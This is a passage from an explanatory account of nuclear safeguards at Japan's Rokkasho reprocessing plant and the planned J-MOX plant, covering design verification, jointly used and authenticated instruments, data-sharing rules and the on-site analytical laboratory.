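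The most important vessel, the input tank, nearly went into service with a serious fault. Japan had built an exact copy at a demonstration facility to learn how the tank behaved. The designers had put sheaths around the air tubes to keep them steady while the contents were mixed. Trials without spent fuel showed that air collected under the sheaths and distorted the pressure readings. At the IAEA's request, the operator cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money.

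If nobody had noticed, the error would have affected every batch. A constant 0.5 per cent error in volume would amount to 40 kg of plutonium a year at full output, or five significant quantities, and no statistical test on the balance could have distinguished it from a real loss. If the problem had appeared only after startup, workers could not simply have gone into the cell to fix it.

Inspectors couldn't check every pipe, so they verified the most important features completely and sampled the rest. They looked at some of the cells again just before those cells were permanently closed. To keep a lasting record, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy developed a laser scanner that maps a cell in three dimensions, so that a later scan would reveal any changes. In 2010, Johnson and Ehinger wrote that the scanner still needed modifying before inspectors could take it back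 into contaminated areas. Without a later scan, the maps show only what the cells looked like before startup.

Some drawings were too sensitive to leave the site. Ehinger and Johnson recommend keeping such documents in the plant under both IAEA and state seals. Inspectors can often check secret equipment indirectly, by watching tests or verifying what surrounds it.

Accounts differ on how well safeguards were fitted into the design. *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from JNFL and the American subsidiary of the French company Orano, presents JNFL as an early practitioner of "safeguards by design", because it built inspection requirements into the process and gave inspectors copies of its own signals. Ehinger and Johnson, however, say that JNFL's contracts made design changes very difficult, and that the IAEA could not yet state its requirements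 when it first received the drawings. Both accounts may be right, because copying a signal is one of the few measures that still work when the requirements arrive late.

### The burden of watching everything

The finished system has more than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance camera systems. They produced about 2 gigabytes of data a day, according to Durst and colleagues. The data was easy to store, but inspectors had to review it. Ehinger and Johnson concluded that there were too many cameras. Reviewing the pictures took inspectors a lot of time even with better software, and in some places the designers had used a camera where a more advanced automatic device might have worked.

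Inspectors needed a single database that would collect the instrument readings, laboratory results and operator's declarations, compare them automatically and flag discrepancies. The IAEA began developing it much too late. JNFL had already settled how it would format and transmit its declarations, and had to change both at considerable cost. Someone also had to walk to the instrument for many tasks that inspectors could in principle have done over the network.

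The sampling system was also too slow for inspectors to take enough random samples at a monthly cut-off time to verify the whole inventory, so they switched to smaller checks about every ten days. If each check had a 20 per cent chance of exposing a false declaration, three independent checks would together have about a 49 per cent chance of exposing one that lasted all month.

The shorter interval also lets the material balance reveal smaller losses. At full output, about 219 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in ten days. With a flow error of 1 per cent, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would be 7 kg, just under a significant quantity. Adding the inventory errors assumed in the earlier example raises this to 12 kg. For a monthly balance, the two figures were 22 and 24 kg. Durst and colleagues confirm that the IAEA chose intervals of seven to ten days because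 a 30-day balance did not seem able to meet the quantity goal.

The IAEA relied heavily on unattended instruments at Rokkasho, partly because the plant is so remote, but Durst and colleagues report that the approach still required inspectors on site at all times. Ehinger and Johnson, after describing 19 installed systems in detail, call the observations of trained inspectors in the plant the most valuable resource of all.

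### Two years of tests and a long wait

The system has had little plutonium to monitor. Construction of the plant began in 1993 and was due to finish in 1997, according to *Rokkasho redux* (Suzuki 2023). Safeguards there formally started on 31 March 2006. The operator ran tests with real spent fuel from 2006 to 2008, and the IAEA approved an integrated safeguards approach for the plant in June 2008.

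Problems with the furnace that melts the liquid waste into glass halted the tests for about three and a half years, according to Adnkronos' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). The plant has still not entered commercial operation. It also had to meet new safety standards after the Fukushima accident, and the review has been slow, partly because JNFL had to rework its model of how the ground beneath the plant would behave in an earthquake.

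In August 2024 JNFL postponed completion for the 27th time, by the count in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024). World Nuclear News' *Further delay to Japanese reprocessing and MOX plants* (2024) reported that JNFL's president had set new targets of fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027, for the reprocessing plant and fiscal 2027 for J-MOX. In June 2025 a company official told The Japan Times that JNFL was "confident to a certain degree" of meeting the target for the reprocessing plant.

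By May 2026 that confidence looked optimistic. Adnkronos reported that the review was about six months behind, although JNFL believed it could make up the time. JNFL also wanted to postpone the final test of the glass furnace until after the plant was complete, and it was uncertain whether the Nuclear Regulation Authority would agree. On 8 June, Saitama Shimbun reported that JNFL had finished its explanations to the Authority. On 3 July, it reported that the governor of Aomori Prefecture, where the plant stands, had called for a new and more achievable schedule. By then the official target of March 2027 had probably become unrealistic.

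Even the existing plan, which JNFL published in January 2026, starts slowly. The plant would process its first 70 tonnes of fuel in the second half of fiscal 2027, extracting 0.6 tonnes of plutonium, and reach 400 tonnes of fuel a year, with 3.2 tonnes of plutonium, in fiscal 2030 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho*, 2026). With an error of 1 per cent, a yearly balance at that level could reliably detect a loss of about 105 kg of plutonium, or 13 significant quantities.

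But 400 tonnes is only half the capacity for which the IAEA designed its system. Nobody has run Rokkasho's safeguards at 800 tonnes a year, or will before the 2030s under this plan. The tests showed that the precision gauges could reach their intended accuracy in the plant, and they allowed staff to calibrate the glove-box detectors with real plutonium. But two years of tests could not show whether inspectors can verify an inventory every ten days, year after year, while the plant runs at full speed, or whether the software can match that many transfers without giving inspectors too many false alarms. They also could not show how much powder will build up in the glove boxes, a problem that surprised PNC at Tokai. Any instruments left from the 2006 startup will be more than twenty years old when the plant starts cutting fuel again.

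## Sharing instruments without sharing trust

IAEA inspectors have very few of Rokkasho's instruments to themselves. Ehinger and Johnson describe 18 measuring, surveillance and sampling systems there, as well as the software that analyses the tank readings. Japan's state inspectors share 17 of the 18, all but the portable equipment for checking bottles of uranium, and JNFL uses at least five of those 17.

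### Why they share

Three sets of detectors cost more than one and may not fit in a glove box or a shielded corridor. Johnson and Ehinger write that the IAEA cannot afford to equip a large reprocessing plant alone, so the state and the operator have to pay part of the cost.

In *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009), Tolk of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and Zendel of the IAEA say that shared equipment can also give the IAEA data it could not get with its own, and that inspectors and technicians may receive less radiation. They cite the model safeguards agreement, which requires the IAEA to make full use of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

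But the IAEA still has to reach its own conclusion. If a shared detector is faulty, inspectors will copy its errors, as they would have copied errors from the operator's gauges at West Valley.

### Treating a partner as an adversary

Before relying on a shared instrument, the IAEA wants assurance that the data come from the stated source and that nobody has altered, removed or replaced them. The operator must not be able to use shared data to shape its declarations. The state and the operator, working together, must not be able to use their knowledge of the system to defeat it or frustrate an investigation. Ehinger and Johnson compare the assurance needed for unattended instruments to what banks and intelligence services expect for sensitive information.

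Collusion is the hardest of these problems, because the state's inspectors use the same equipment and know its weak points. Tolk and Zendel write that designers have to assume an adversary that knows everything about the instrument except the passwords and secret keys, and probably has a copy to practise on. This adversary can make an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages and reach every cable that isn't sealed. It can also put shielding or radiation sources near a detector to change its readings.

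Partners who have paid for part of the equipment often resent this and ask why the IAEA doesn't trust them. Tolk and Zendel reply that such trust would often let the partners alter the equipment or the data. Only the IAEA's Director General could order inspectors to extend it. Tolk and Zendel are also often asked whether anyone has ever tried to tamper with the IAEA's equipment. They say "I don't know" is the only valid answer if the equipment isn't adequately protected.

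This protection also benefits the operator. Tolk, Merkle and Aparo (2008), in *The Impact of Safeguards Authentication Measures on the Facility Operator*, point out that errors in unprotected data could put an honest plant under suspicion of diverting material.

### Seals, signatures and cross-checks

Tolk and colleagues use "authentication" to cover everything that lets inspectors trust an instrument and its data. It begins with the tamper-indicating enclosure, a sealed cabinet that shows if anyone has broken in, though it doesn't keep people out. The detector, the electronics and any secret keys have to be inside one. Cables that carry raw signals run through sealed conduits for the same reason.

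An inspector then has to examine all these surfaces, which requires an escort from the plant and sometimes scaffolding. Instruments can do some of the inspection. An optical time-domain reflectometer, for example, sends pulses of light down a fibre and times the reflections, so it can show where someone has cut or spliced the fibre.

Designers can reduce the area to inspect by digitally signing the data as close to the detector as possible. The electronics use a secret key to calculate a signature for each record. If anyone changes the record, the signature no longer matches, and nobody without the key can make a new one. The check also has to show when the instrument took the reading, or someone could submit last week's genuine reading as today's. Signed data can travel over unprotected cables. In at least one installation, according to Tolk and colleagues, the host country's network carries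 the data and its computers store them.

Keeping a signed reading secret also requires encryption, because a signature doesn't hide it. The IAEA treats any unencrypted data that leave a sealed enclosure as data it has shared.

Neither method helps if the detector accurately records a staged situation. If someone puts a neutron source beside a detector, the misleading reading will still carry a valid signature. A sealed reference source, like the californium at Tokai's fuel plant, shows whether the detector still works, but inspectors need other evidence to find out whether the situation is real. They compare readings from neighbouring instruments, as with tank levels at Rokkasho, and visit at short notice to watch, measure or take samples. For tanks, they can also connect their own portable pressure gauge and check it against the installed one.

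Even the inspectors' own precision gauges on Rokkasho's 12 most important vessels connect to the plant's bubbling tubes. A change in the airflow could therefore distort a reading without anyone touching the gauge. The IAEA also monitors the airflow on the two most critical vessels, the input and output accountancy tanks.

The plant's sampling system shows how inspectors can authenticate equipment they don't own. JNFL's pneumatic tubes carry small sample containers around the plant at 20 metres per second. Inspectors load their own empty containers at one end, and sensors they installed along the route record when each one passes. A 400-metre journey should take 20 seconds, so a container that took two minutes would need an explanation, because somebody might have stopped it to swap the contents.

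Before the IAEA approves any safeguards equipment, its own experts or an outside party must look for ways to defeat it. A joint arrangement also needs a second analysis of the equipment as the partners will actually use it, and approval from the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards. Ehinger and Johnson say that every system should have a third-party test, including those that only the IAEA uses.

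### The operator declares first

The IAEA generally tries not to share its data, but nearly every joint arrangement involves some sharing. The main protection is that neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the inspectors' measurements until the operator has submitted its declaration.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a canister holds 10 kg of plutonium and the inspectors' instrument reads 0.5 per cent too high. An honest operator declares 10 kg, the inspectors measure 10.05 kg, and the 50-gram difference gives them a chance to discover the instrument's error. An operator who sees the reading first can declare 10.05 kg. The two figures then agree, but the books show 50 grams leaving the process that are still in it. The operator can remove those 50 grams without affecting the material unaccounted for (MUF). After 160 canisters, the operator has 8 kg, or one significant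 quantity. A plant with a yearly flow of 8 tonnes would fill 160 canisters in about ten weeks.

Even when the operator is honest, its measurements are no longer independent of the inspectors' if it rechecks its figures only when the two disagree.

Delay doesn't remove the risk completely. An operator that receives each reading a month late can still compare a year's worth with its own figures, work out that the instrument reads high, and use this in later declarations. That is a good reason to withhold some data permanently, and Tolk and Zendel say this may happen.

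The rule is also hard to apply to instruments the operator needs to run the plant. JNFL can't wait for a declaration before it reads the levels in its own tanks, so for the 80 vessels where inspectors receive a copy of its signal, it sees the data at least as soon as they do. Inspectors have to rely on cross-checks for those vessels. The operator's accounting staff also have to produce declarations quickly under the rule. Tolk and colleagues think joint use may not be appropriate if the delay would seriously interfere with the plant's work.

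Shared data can also reveal how the monitoring system works. A partner who watches a live data stream knows when an instrument has failed and could exploit the gap. At Rokkasho's fuel pools, radiation detectors speed up the video recorder. When one sensor triggers another like this, someone could experiment to find out what is too weak to trigger it, so Tolk and Zendel want the trigger signal disguised.

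### What sharing cost at Rokkasho

Most of the shared systems at Rokkasho had little or no authentication when installed. Adding it later raised their total cost significantly, according to Ehinger and Johnson, who give no amounts. They think early consultation and proper vulnerability tests would have avoided much of the expense.

Tolk and colleagues describe such a mistake at a plant they don't name. The designers had put the electronics that digitised the signals far from the sensors and had run the cables between them without sealed conduit. Workers then had to fit several hundred metres of conduit in the finished plant. They could pull the cable only through short lengths, so they also had to add sealed junction boxes, and inspectors had more seals to check. Much of the conduit would have been unnecessary if the electronics had been next to the sensors.

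The IAEA's written policy on joint use, which Tolk and colleagues cite, took effect on 26 April 2006, less than four weeks after safeguards formally began at Rokkasho. The detailed rules may have come too late to guide the designers, though there may have been an earlier version. The need for authentication was already well known, because by 1992 LASCAR had called for it.

The IAEA planned to share JNFL's system for measuring drums of low-activity waste from the powder line, which uses neutrons and gamma rays, but gave up because it could not justify the cost of authenticating the system. Inspectors now remeasure randomly chosen drums with a gamma-ray spectrometer on a trolley. Each measurement takes about 15 minutes and should detect less than a gram of plutonium, though it gives only a rough estimate of the amount. This works because a drum stays unchanged until an inspector arrives. Inspectors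 can't replace the tank gauges in the same way, because those measure solution that moves through a sealed cell.

Operators also lose some control over equipment they share. After authenticating the equipment, the IAEA seals it. IAEA staff must then maintain every part that matters for security, though the operator doesn't have to pay for that maintenance. The operator may not open the cabinet without an inspector present, even if the instrument has failed. Software updates need the IAEA's approval and may require a new vulnerability study.

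After this experience, Ehinger and Johnson strongly recommended in 2009 that the operator, the state and the IAEA each have their own instruments wherever possible. They thought equipment owned and controlled by the IAEA might have been cheaper in the end. A year later they wrote more cautiously that separate systems "may be a better choice when possible". They also accepted that lack of space would always force the parties to share some equipment.

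Their recommendation goes somewhat beyond their evidence. Rokkasho shows that authenticating shared instruments after installing them is expensive, but not what sharing would have cost if the designers had planned for it, or what a second set of instruments would have cost to buy, install and maintain. The case for separate ownership is strongest where inspectors can bring their own equipment, as they do with the waste drums.

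### A second attempt at J-MOX

At the fuel fabrication plant next door, the IAEA and Japan have again chosen to share instruments. Chew, Emmer and colleagues (2024), in *J-MOX Project*, write that most of the monitoring will rely on jointly used, unattended instruments and cameras, each owned and maintained by one of three organisations: the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office or JNFL. They argue that nobody could safeguard such a large and complex plant without pooling resources. Staff of all three organisations wrote the paper, so it presents the partnership favourably.

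The main difference from Rokkasho is the Joint Technical Committee, which the parties set up in early 2006, more than four years before construction began. The committee reviews the requirements for each shared instrument, then the design, the test plan and the test results, and must approve each before work on the next stage begins. It also approves maintenance plans. These reviews should catch an instrument that lacks authentication before it is built, when the design is still easy to change. The committee has also pushed for standard components and data software, so that inspectors don't have to learn and protect a different design for every instrument.

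The members meet twice a year, mostly at Rokkasho, and since 2023 the IAEA, the Japan Safeguards Office and JNFL have also held video meetings every two weeks. At the IAEA's request, JNFL has led virtual tours of rooms it had not yet built, so the three could agree where to put the equipment.

The hardest test of this approach may be the Glove Box Unattended Assay and Monitoring system, which will measure the plutonium left in J-MOX's glove boxes. The system belongs to JNFL, and Los Alamos is developing it under contract to the company. The IAEA wants a copy of the signals so it can draw its own conclusions. In 2024 it still had to determine how to split the signals securely and authenticate the data. Chew and colleagues report that the IAEA had asked for American support to do this work with Los Alamos. The laboratory knows the detectors better than anyone, but it would be helping the IAEA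 guard against possible misuse of a system it built for the operator, so an outside vulnerability test would be especially useful.

Thomas, Hymel and colleagues describe a precedent for splitting signals in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. EDAS copies data from an operator's instrument and sends the copy to inspectors under cryptographic protection. Sandia developed the device and tested it with Euratom at the Springfields fuel factory in England, on data from a barcode scanner and a weighing scale. According to *Enhanced Data Authentication System*, inspectors need to know that the copy is secure, true and complete, and the operator needs to know that the connection won't put the plant's work at unacceptable risk.

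Thomas and colleagues suggest using the device to complement the inspectors' own instruments, for example to help explain an anomaly. The IAEA intends to go further with the glove-box system and base conclusions on the split signal. If the detector's reading is false, the copy will be false too, so the detector and everything between it and the split would also need protection. Sandia National Laboratories (2014) still listed a tamper-indicating enclosure among possible additions to its device.

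Chew and colleagues write that, because of delays at J-MOX, JNFL will have to store equipment that has arrived before the building is ready, and that software may be out of date by the time the plant opens. Under the rules that Tolk and colleagues describe, stored equipment must stay in a tamper-indicating enclosure if an unauthorised person might reach it. A locked cupboard isn't enough, because someone could alter the software without leaving a trace.

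Recent research addresses this kind of risk. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Institute of Nuclear Materials Management Annual Meeting 2026* lists a talk for 3 August on checking software and firmware quickly in the field. Inspectors could use such a check on an instrument that had spent years in storage. *Development of tamper-indicating devices to support the modernization of nuclear inventory management* proposes seals with unique built-in variations, which would make them harder to counterfeit. The design was still conceptual, and inspectors would have to record each seal's variations before it left their custody.

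## The jointly run laboratory at Rokkasho and its European predecessors

In the early 1990s, sending samples to the IAEA's laboratory in Austria could delay results by up to three months, too long to meet a one-month detection goal. Around 2000, Euratom opened laboratories inside the reprocessing plants at Sellafield in Britain and La Hague in France, and Rokkasho's followed in 2004.

### Why analyse samples at the plant

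Dissolved spent fuel is highly radioactive, and sending even a little plutonium abroad takes a lot of preparation and paperwork. Ehinger and Johnson write that samples are dried before they go to Seibersdorf, the IAEA's main laboratory near Vienna. A laboratory at the plant can work with larger portions and return the leftovers to the process, so it produces less waste.

Shipping samples also creates a security problem, because the operator's staff help to prepare them for transport and so handle the evidence used to check the operator's own figures. A laboratory on the site gives inspectors better control of the samples. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, points out that inspectors there can also measure again quickly if their result disagrees with the operator's. If they had to wait three months, the plant might already have turned the solution into powder.

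The LASCAR forum recommended an on-site laboratory for Rokkasho partly to reduce shipping costs. But such a laboratory is expensive, and most of the expense doesn't depend on how many samples it receives. The one at Sellafield cost £5.1 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which reported that total costs would still fall. Spread over ten years, that investment would come to £510 a sample at 1,000 samples a year, or nearly £6,400 a sample at 80 a year.

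### Sellafield and La Hague

A European Commission research institute near the small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe analysed the plant's samples, with IAEA inspectors taking part. To get results faster, the institute developed the hybrid K-edge densitometer, an X-ray instrument that on-site laboratories now use for much of their work.

Sellafield had no such laboratory nearby. Most of its samples went to Karlsruhe, according to *Breakthrough for nuclear safeguards as onsite laboratory is inaugurated in Sellafield*, a notice from CORDIS, the Commission's research news service. The Euratom Treaty covers all civil nuclear material in its member states, including those with nuclear weapons, so Euratom had to check the output of both Sellafield and La Hague. By the 1990s that output amounted to several tonnes of plutonium and uranium-235 a year.

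Euratom's safeguards directorate accepted the idea of analysing samples on site in the late 1980s. The Karlsruhe institute designed and built the Sellafield laboratory with the operator, BNFL. The laboratory relied heavily on robots and could analyse up to 1,000 samples a year, with results within 48 hours. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Euratom, BNFL and the institute had to reconcile their different working practices before the safety authorities would agree to the laboratory.

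The second laboratory opened at La Hague on 6 June 2000. In its press release *Inauguration of the Analytical On-Site Laboratory at La Hague* (2000), Areva promised results within days and far fewer shipments of radioactive samples.

Neither laboratory used analysts from the plant or the host country. The Joint Research Centre's Karlsruhe institute ran both for the Commission's energy directorate. At La Hague, Joint Research Centre staff still do the analysis, while the directorate owns the laboratory and employs the inspectors who use the results.

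Two or three analysts travel from Karlsruhe to La Hague each week, for about 45 weeks a year. They also maintain and repair the equipment, some of which the Centre has to develop itself because few commercial instruments are ready for use with highly radioactive material. The Covid-19 pandemic closed the laboratory for only a few extra weeks. The laboratory has analysed about 15,000 samples in over two decades, or roughly 650 a year, which is five to seven per analyst per week on site.

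The Commission now appears to run only one of the two laboratories, the one at La Hague. The Joint Research Centre's *EU Contributions to Safeguards* (2022) lists La Hague as the only on-site laboratory among the Centre's tasks. Britain had left Euratom two years earlier, so the Commission's analysts had presumably stopped working at Sellafield.

### Setting up at Rokkasho

The Rokkasho laboratory occupies rooms in JNFL's analysis building, inside the reprocessing plant. The Japanese government owns the laboratory, first through the science ministry and now through the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The Nuclear Material Control Center and the IAEA share the equipment. The Center has a legal mandate for this work because the government designated it in December 1999 to carry out inspections and analyse the resulting samples.

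The Joint Research Centre helped set up the laboratory, according to CORDIS's *JRC's onsite nuclear safety labs mark 10th anniversary*, which called it the only one of its kind outside the European Union. The Centre and the IAEA tested the installed instruments together before the laboratory opened. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* (2004) set the goal of meeting the international target values, which are the measurement uncertainties the IAEA expects a competent laboratory to achieve in routine work. The laboratory began operating on 20 December 2004, about 15 months before safeguards formally started at the plant.

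The Center had 174 staff and officers in April 2026, including inspectors and data specialists as well as analysts. Its budget for inspections and analysis throughout Japan is 3.48 billion yen for fiscal 2026. The Center also runs a laboratory at Tokai, which receives samples by road from the country's other nuclear plants.

The Rokkasho laboratory has never had a normal workload. An IAEA (2012) fact sheet reported that it was analysing about 80 samples a year and could handle 350 once the plant was fully operational. Even 350 is modest for a laboratory of this kind, since La Hague's average is almost twice that, and it is also modest for the plant. If inspectors used all 350 for the inventory checks they plan to make about every ten days, they would have just under ten samples for each check and none for the fuel entering or the plutonium leaving.

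### The journey of one sample

The inspectors first give JNFL a schedule of the samples they want. They then load their own containers, called jugs, into a feeding machine. Each jug is a cartridge holding a small plastic vial that has a rubber-like seal across its mouth and almost no air inside.

When JNFL's operators give the command, the machine sends a jug through the pneumatic tubes to a sampling bench. The plant has 23 of these benches in six buildings, and each can take samples from up to 24 vessels. At the bench, a hollow needle pierces the seal, and the vacuum in the vial draws in solution from the chosen vessel. The jug then travels to the laboratory without anyone carrying it.

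JNFL has light-beam sensors along the tubes to check that jugs take the right route and don't jam. The inspectors have their own sensors, which time each jug and show whether it goes to JNFL's laboratory or theirs.

The timing can't show that the liquid in the vial represents the whole tank. According to Ehinger and Johnson, the system also confirms that each sampling point is still connected to the declared bench. But JNFL owns the bench, mixes the tank and operates the controls, so the inspectors also need the records from their tank gauges.

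Evaporation is a more ordinary problem, which Ehinger and Johnson want designers of future sampling systems to examine. If half a per cent of the liquid evaporates on the way to the laboratory, the plutonium concentration will appear about half a per cent too high. That error is several times larger than the uncertainty of the laboratory's best method.

### X-rays for a quick answer

Analysts normally use the densitometer first, because it doesn't destroy the sample or require chemical separation. As at Tokai, the instrument measures a jump in X-ray absorption. In dissolved spent fuel, this gives the concentration of uranium, because uranium is about a hundred times more abundant than plutonium.

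The "hybrid" part of the instrument measures the plutonium. The X-rays also make the uranium and plutonium atoms emit X-rays of their own, at slightly different energies. Comparing the two signals gives the ratio of plutonium to uranium, and the analyst multiplies:

plutonium concentration = uranium concentration × plutonium-to-uranium ratio

Suppose the absorption measurement gives 250 grams of uranium per litre and the ratio of plutonium to uranium is 1 to 100. The solution then contains 2.5 grams of plutonium per litre. If the tank holds 4,000 litres, that is 10 kg of plutonium.

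The Joint Research Centre says the method's uncertainty is below 1 per cent for concentrations above 0.5 grams per litre, and that results are available within a few days. In the example, 1 per cent would be 100 grams of plutonium. The result depends on properties of the solution such as acidity, so analysts have to calibrate the instrument with similar solutions. At La Hague they make these from leftover samples and determine the exact composition by mass spectrometry.

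### Mass spectrometry for an exact one

A mass spectrometer sorts atoms by weight. The analyst heats a speck of the sample until its atoms evaporate and become electrically charged. A high voltage accelerates them, and a magnet bends the paths of light atoms more than those of heavy ones. Each isotope therefore lands in a different place, and the instrument can compare how many atoms of each there are.

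This gives the ratios between isotopes, but not the amount of plutonium. To find the amount, the analyst uses isotope dilution, which is like estimating the number of fish in a pond by adding a known number of marked fish. Before the measurement, the analyst adds a "spike", a precisely known quantity of plutonium with a different mix of isotopes. The more plutonium the sample contained, the less the spike changes its isotopic ratios.

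The calculation is short if the spike is pure plutonium-239 and the sample contains only plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Write R for the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239:

plutonium-239 in the sample = spike × R after mixing ÷ (R before mixing − R after mixing)

Suppose R is 0.40 in the sample and falls to 0.20 after the analyst adds 2 mg of plutonium-239. The original sample therefore contained 2 × 0.20 ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = 2 mg of plutonium-239. It also contained 0.40 times as much plutonium-240, or 0.8 mg, so the total is 2.8 mg.

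The method is accurate because it depends on ratios. Once the spike and the sample are thoroughly mixed, the analyst can spill half the solution and still get the right answer. In this example, an error of 0.01 per cent in one of the ratios changes the result by only about 0.02 per cent. But an error of 0.1 per cent in the amount of spike puts the result off by 0.1 per cent. The IAEA and the Joint Research Centre, which both produce spikes, therefore check each other's.

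According to the Joint Research Centre, isotope dilution can reach an uncertainty of about 0.1 per cent, or 10 grams for the tank holding 10 kg. But it takes much more work than the densitometer. Casteleyn, Duinslaeger and colleagues (2010), in *The Euratom Safeguards On-Site Laboratories at the Reprocessing Plants of La Hague*, report that the European laboratories used it on only about 10 per cent of samples. They used it to calibrate and check the densitometers, and the Centre says the laboratory at La Hague also uses it to settle disagreements with the operator.

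Casteleyn and colleagues also write that measurement accuracy at the two laboratories improved from about 1 per cent to better than 0.1 per cent in ten years. Since the Centre still gives "better than 1 per cent" for the densitometer, the 0.1 per cent figure probably applies to mass spectrometry, which is used for a minority of samples.

### Skipping the chemistry

Much of the extra work comes from having to separate uranium, plutonium and americium chemically before measuring them. A mass spectrometer can't distinguish plutonium-238 from uranium-238, or plutonium-241 from the americium-241 it decays into, because the two in each pair have practically the same mass.

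Analysts at Rokkasho and Seibersdorf tested whether they could skip this step and published the results in 2013. They prepared mixtures of known composition, with plutonium-to-uranium ratios from 10:1 to 1:100. Both laboratories measured the mixtures on the same make of mass spectrometer.

The uranium results were mixed because plutonium-238 added to the signal from uranium-238, sometimes enough to distort the measured enrichment. The plutonium results were much better. The measured ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the most important one for safeguards at Rokkasho, was within 0.01 per cent of the certified value even with a hundredfold excess of uranium.

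This was a strong result, but it covered only one ratio, in clean mixtures prepared for the test. To calculate the total plutonium, analysts also need the amounts of plutonium-238 and plutonium-241. In *A rapid determination of high concentration Pu in safeguards samples*, Kim, Bosko and Nakazawa describe a method that measures those two isotopes by gamma ray and the others with the mass spectrometer.

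They tried the combined method on samples inspectors took at Rokkasho between 2010 and 2017. For 182 samples of pure plutonium, the results differed from those of the full procedure by no more than 0.15 per cent on average. For 74 samples containing one to two parts of uranium per part of plutonium, the average difference was no more than 0.10 per cent. Dissolved spent fuel has a far higher ratio of uranium to plutonium, so these results are little evidence of how well the method works on the samples used to measure how much plutonium enters the process.

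### Checking the laboratory

Comparing two methods in the same laboratory can miss an error that affects both. If the spike contains less plutonium than its certificate states, the full procedure, the shortcut, and a densitometer calibrated against the mass spectrometer will all give results that are too high. To find such an error, the laboratory has to measure samples whose composition someone else has determined.

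Since 2008, the Rokkasho laboratory has taken part in more Japanese and international trials in which several laboratories analyse the same material, according to *Continuous Analytical Performances Monitoring at the On Site Laboratory* (Duhamel, Decaillon and colleagues, 2014). The scheduled trials cover most of its methods.

Duhamel and colleagues use analysis of variance to divide the errors into random, systematic and long-term systematic errors. Suppose analysts measure the same solution five times on each of six days. The scatter among one day's five results shows the random error. If the daily averages differ by more than that scatter can explain, something changes from day to day, such as the calibration. If all six averages lie on the same side of the certified value, the laboratory has a lasting bias.

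The last of these matters most for the material balance. A lasting bias of 0.1 per cent in a flow of 8 tonnes would amount to 8 kg, which is exactly one significant quantity. The laboratory's best method is therefore nearly accurate enough for an inspector to detect the loss of one significant quantity, but only if the volume measurement and sampling add almost no error. In practice they do add error, and most samples probably go through the less exact densitometer.

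Ehinger and Johnson describe the laboratory's results as equal in quality to Seibersdorf's. The joint test with plutonium and uranium mixtures supports this claim for the mass spectrometers, but it doesn't cover the densitometer or the handling of samples on the way to the instrument.

### Two authorities, one set of instruments

Japan and the IAEA share a laboratory but have to reach separate conclusions. This is more delicate than at La Hague, where the analysts work for the European Commission, not France. At Rokkasho, the Japanese analysts work for an organisation that the inspected state designates and mostly pays for. The state also owns the laboratory, which is inside the operator's building.

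Ehinger and Johnson say that for each side to trust its own results, the two sides need rules for keeping an unbroken record of every sample and analysis, controlling the instruments and software, and deciding what the IAEA shares with the state. They add that the laboratory should send its results directly to the inspectors' data system.

This protects the IAEA against interference but doesn't give it a second measurement, so agreement between the two authorities shows very little. Comparison with the operator is stronger because JNFL measures its own samples in its own laboratory. The Nuclear Material Control Center tests statistically whether JNFL's declared values agree with the inspectors' results.

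The laboratory also can't keep samples as anonymous as Seibersdorf does. Samples reach Seibersdorf in bar-coded containers, and the scientists there don't know which country they come from. An analyst at Rokkasho always knows which plant a sample comes from, and a code could hide only the tank. Sending an occasional sample to Seibersdorf would therefore still be useful, even if the results took much longer.

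### What happens if it breaks down

At full speed, the plant would depend heavily on the laboratory. Without its analyses, inspectors could not verify JNFL's declared concentrations and would lose the curium-to-plutonium ratio that several waste instruments rely on.

The densitometer is the most obvious weak point. Kim and colleagues warn that if it failed suddenly, every sample meant for it would have to be analyzed by isotope dilution, and the laboratory might miss its deadlines. Their shortcut would only partly help, because it still needs a working mass spectrometer and suits only samples rich in plutonium.

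Losing the whole laboratory would be harder to deal with. Kikuchi, Sato and Tokai (2023) write in *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* that shipping the samples elsewhere would be impractical because there would be too many and each would need preparing. JNFL, which employs all three, has therefore agreed with the IAEA and the Japan Safeguards Office to make its own laboratory available for the inspectors' analyses.

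This would keep results coming, but inspectors would again be relying on the operator's equipment. Kikuchi and colleagues acknowledge that JNFL built the laboratory to control the process and keep its own accounts, and they list authenticating samples and procedures among the difficulties. Inspectors could reduce the risk by watching the analyses and slipping in samples whose composition only they know. They would still be checking JNFL's figures with JNFL's instruments, so the plan is much more convincing for an interruption of a few weeks than for one of a year.

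The plan also works better for some failures than for others. It would help if an instrument broke or radioactive contamination closed the inspectors' rooms. But both laboratories receive samples through the same network of tubes, so a failure there could cut off both. An earthquake that damaged one laboratory could easily damage the other. In such a case the plant itself might have to stop, which would give inspectors more time.

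### Reviewing the operator's laboratory

JNFL's laboratory analyses thousands of samples, many times more than the inspectors can. Most of its results will never be compared with an independent analysis, so the inspectors also want to know how the laboratory works.

*Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (Sato, Toervenyi and colleagues, 2014) describes how specialists from the IAEA and the Japanese authorities, together with JNFL, have reviewed these analyses several times since 2012. They check whether JNFL has made the improvements it promised, read its quality documents, watch staff demonstrate the procedures and examine how it has performed in comparisons with other laboratories. The reviews have produced a series of recommendations.

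A review like this can reveal mistakes that a comparison of results might leave unexplained. Anyone looking for such mistakes while watching the analyses at Karlsruhe could have noticed that the operator was filtering the samples. Such a review can also help JNFL state its measurement errors correctly, which the operator at Tokai had failed to do.

It is much less useful against a dishonest operator. Staff can follow a procedure perfectly while specialists watch, then record a false number the next day. To catch that, inspectors have to analyse a sample the operator could not predict they would choose. Rokkasho's sampling system makes this difficult because inspectors have to schedule their samples well in advance.

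## Since 2004: random inspections and the design of J-MOX

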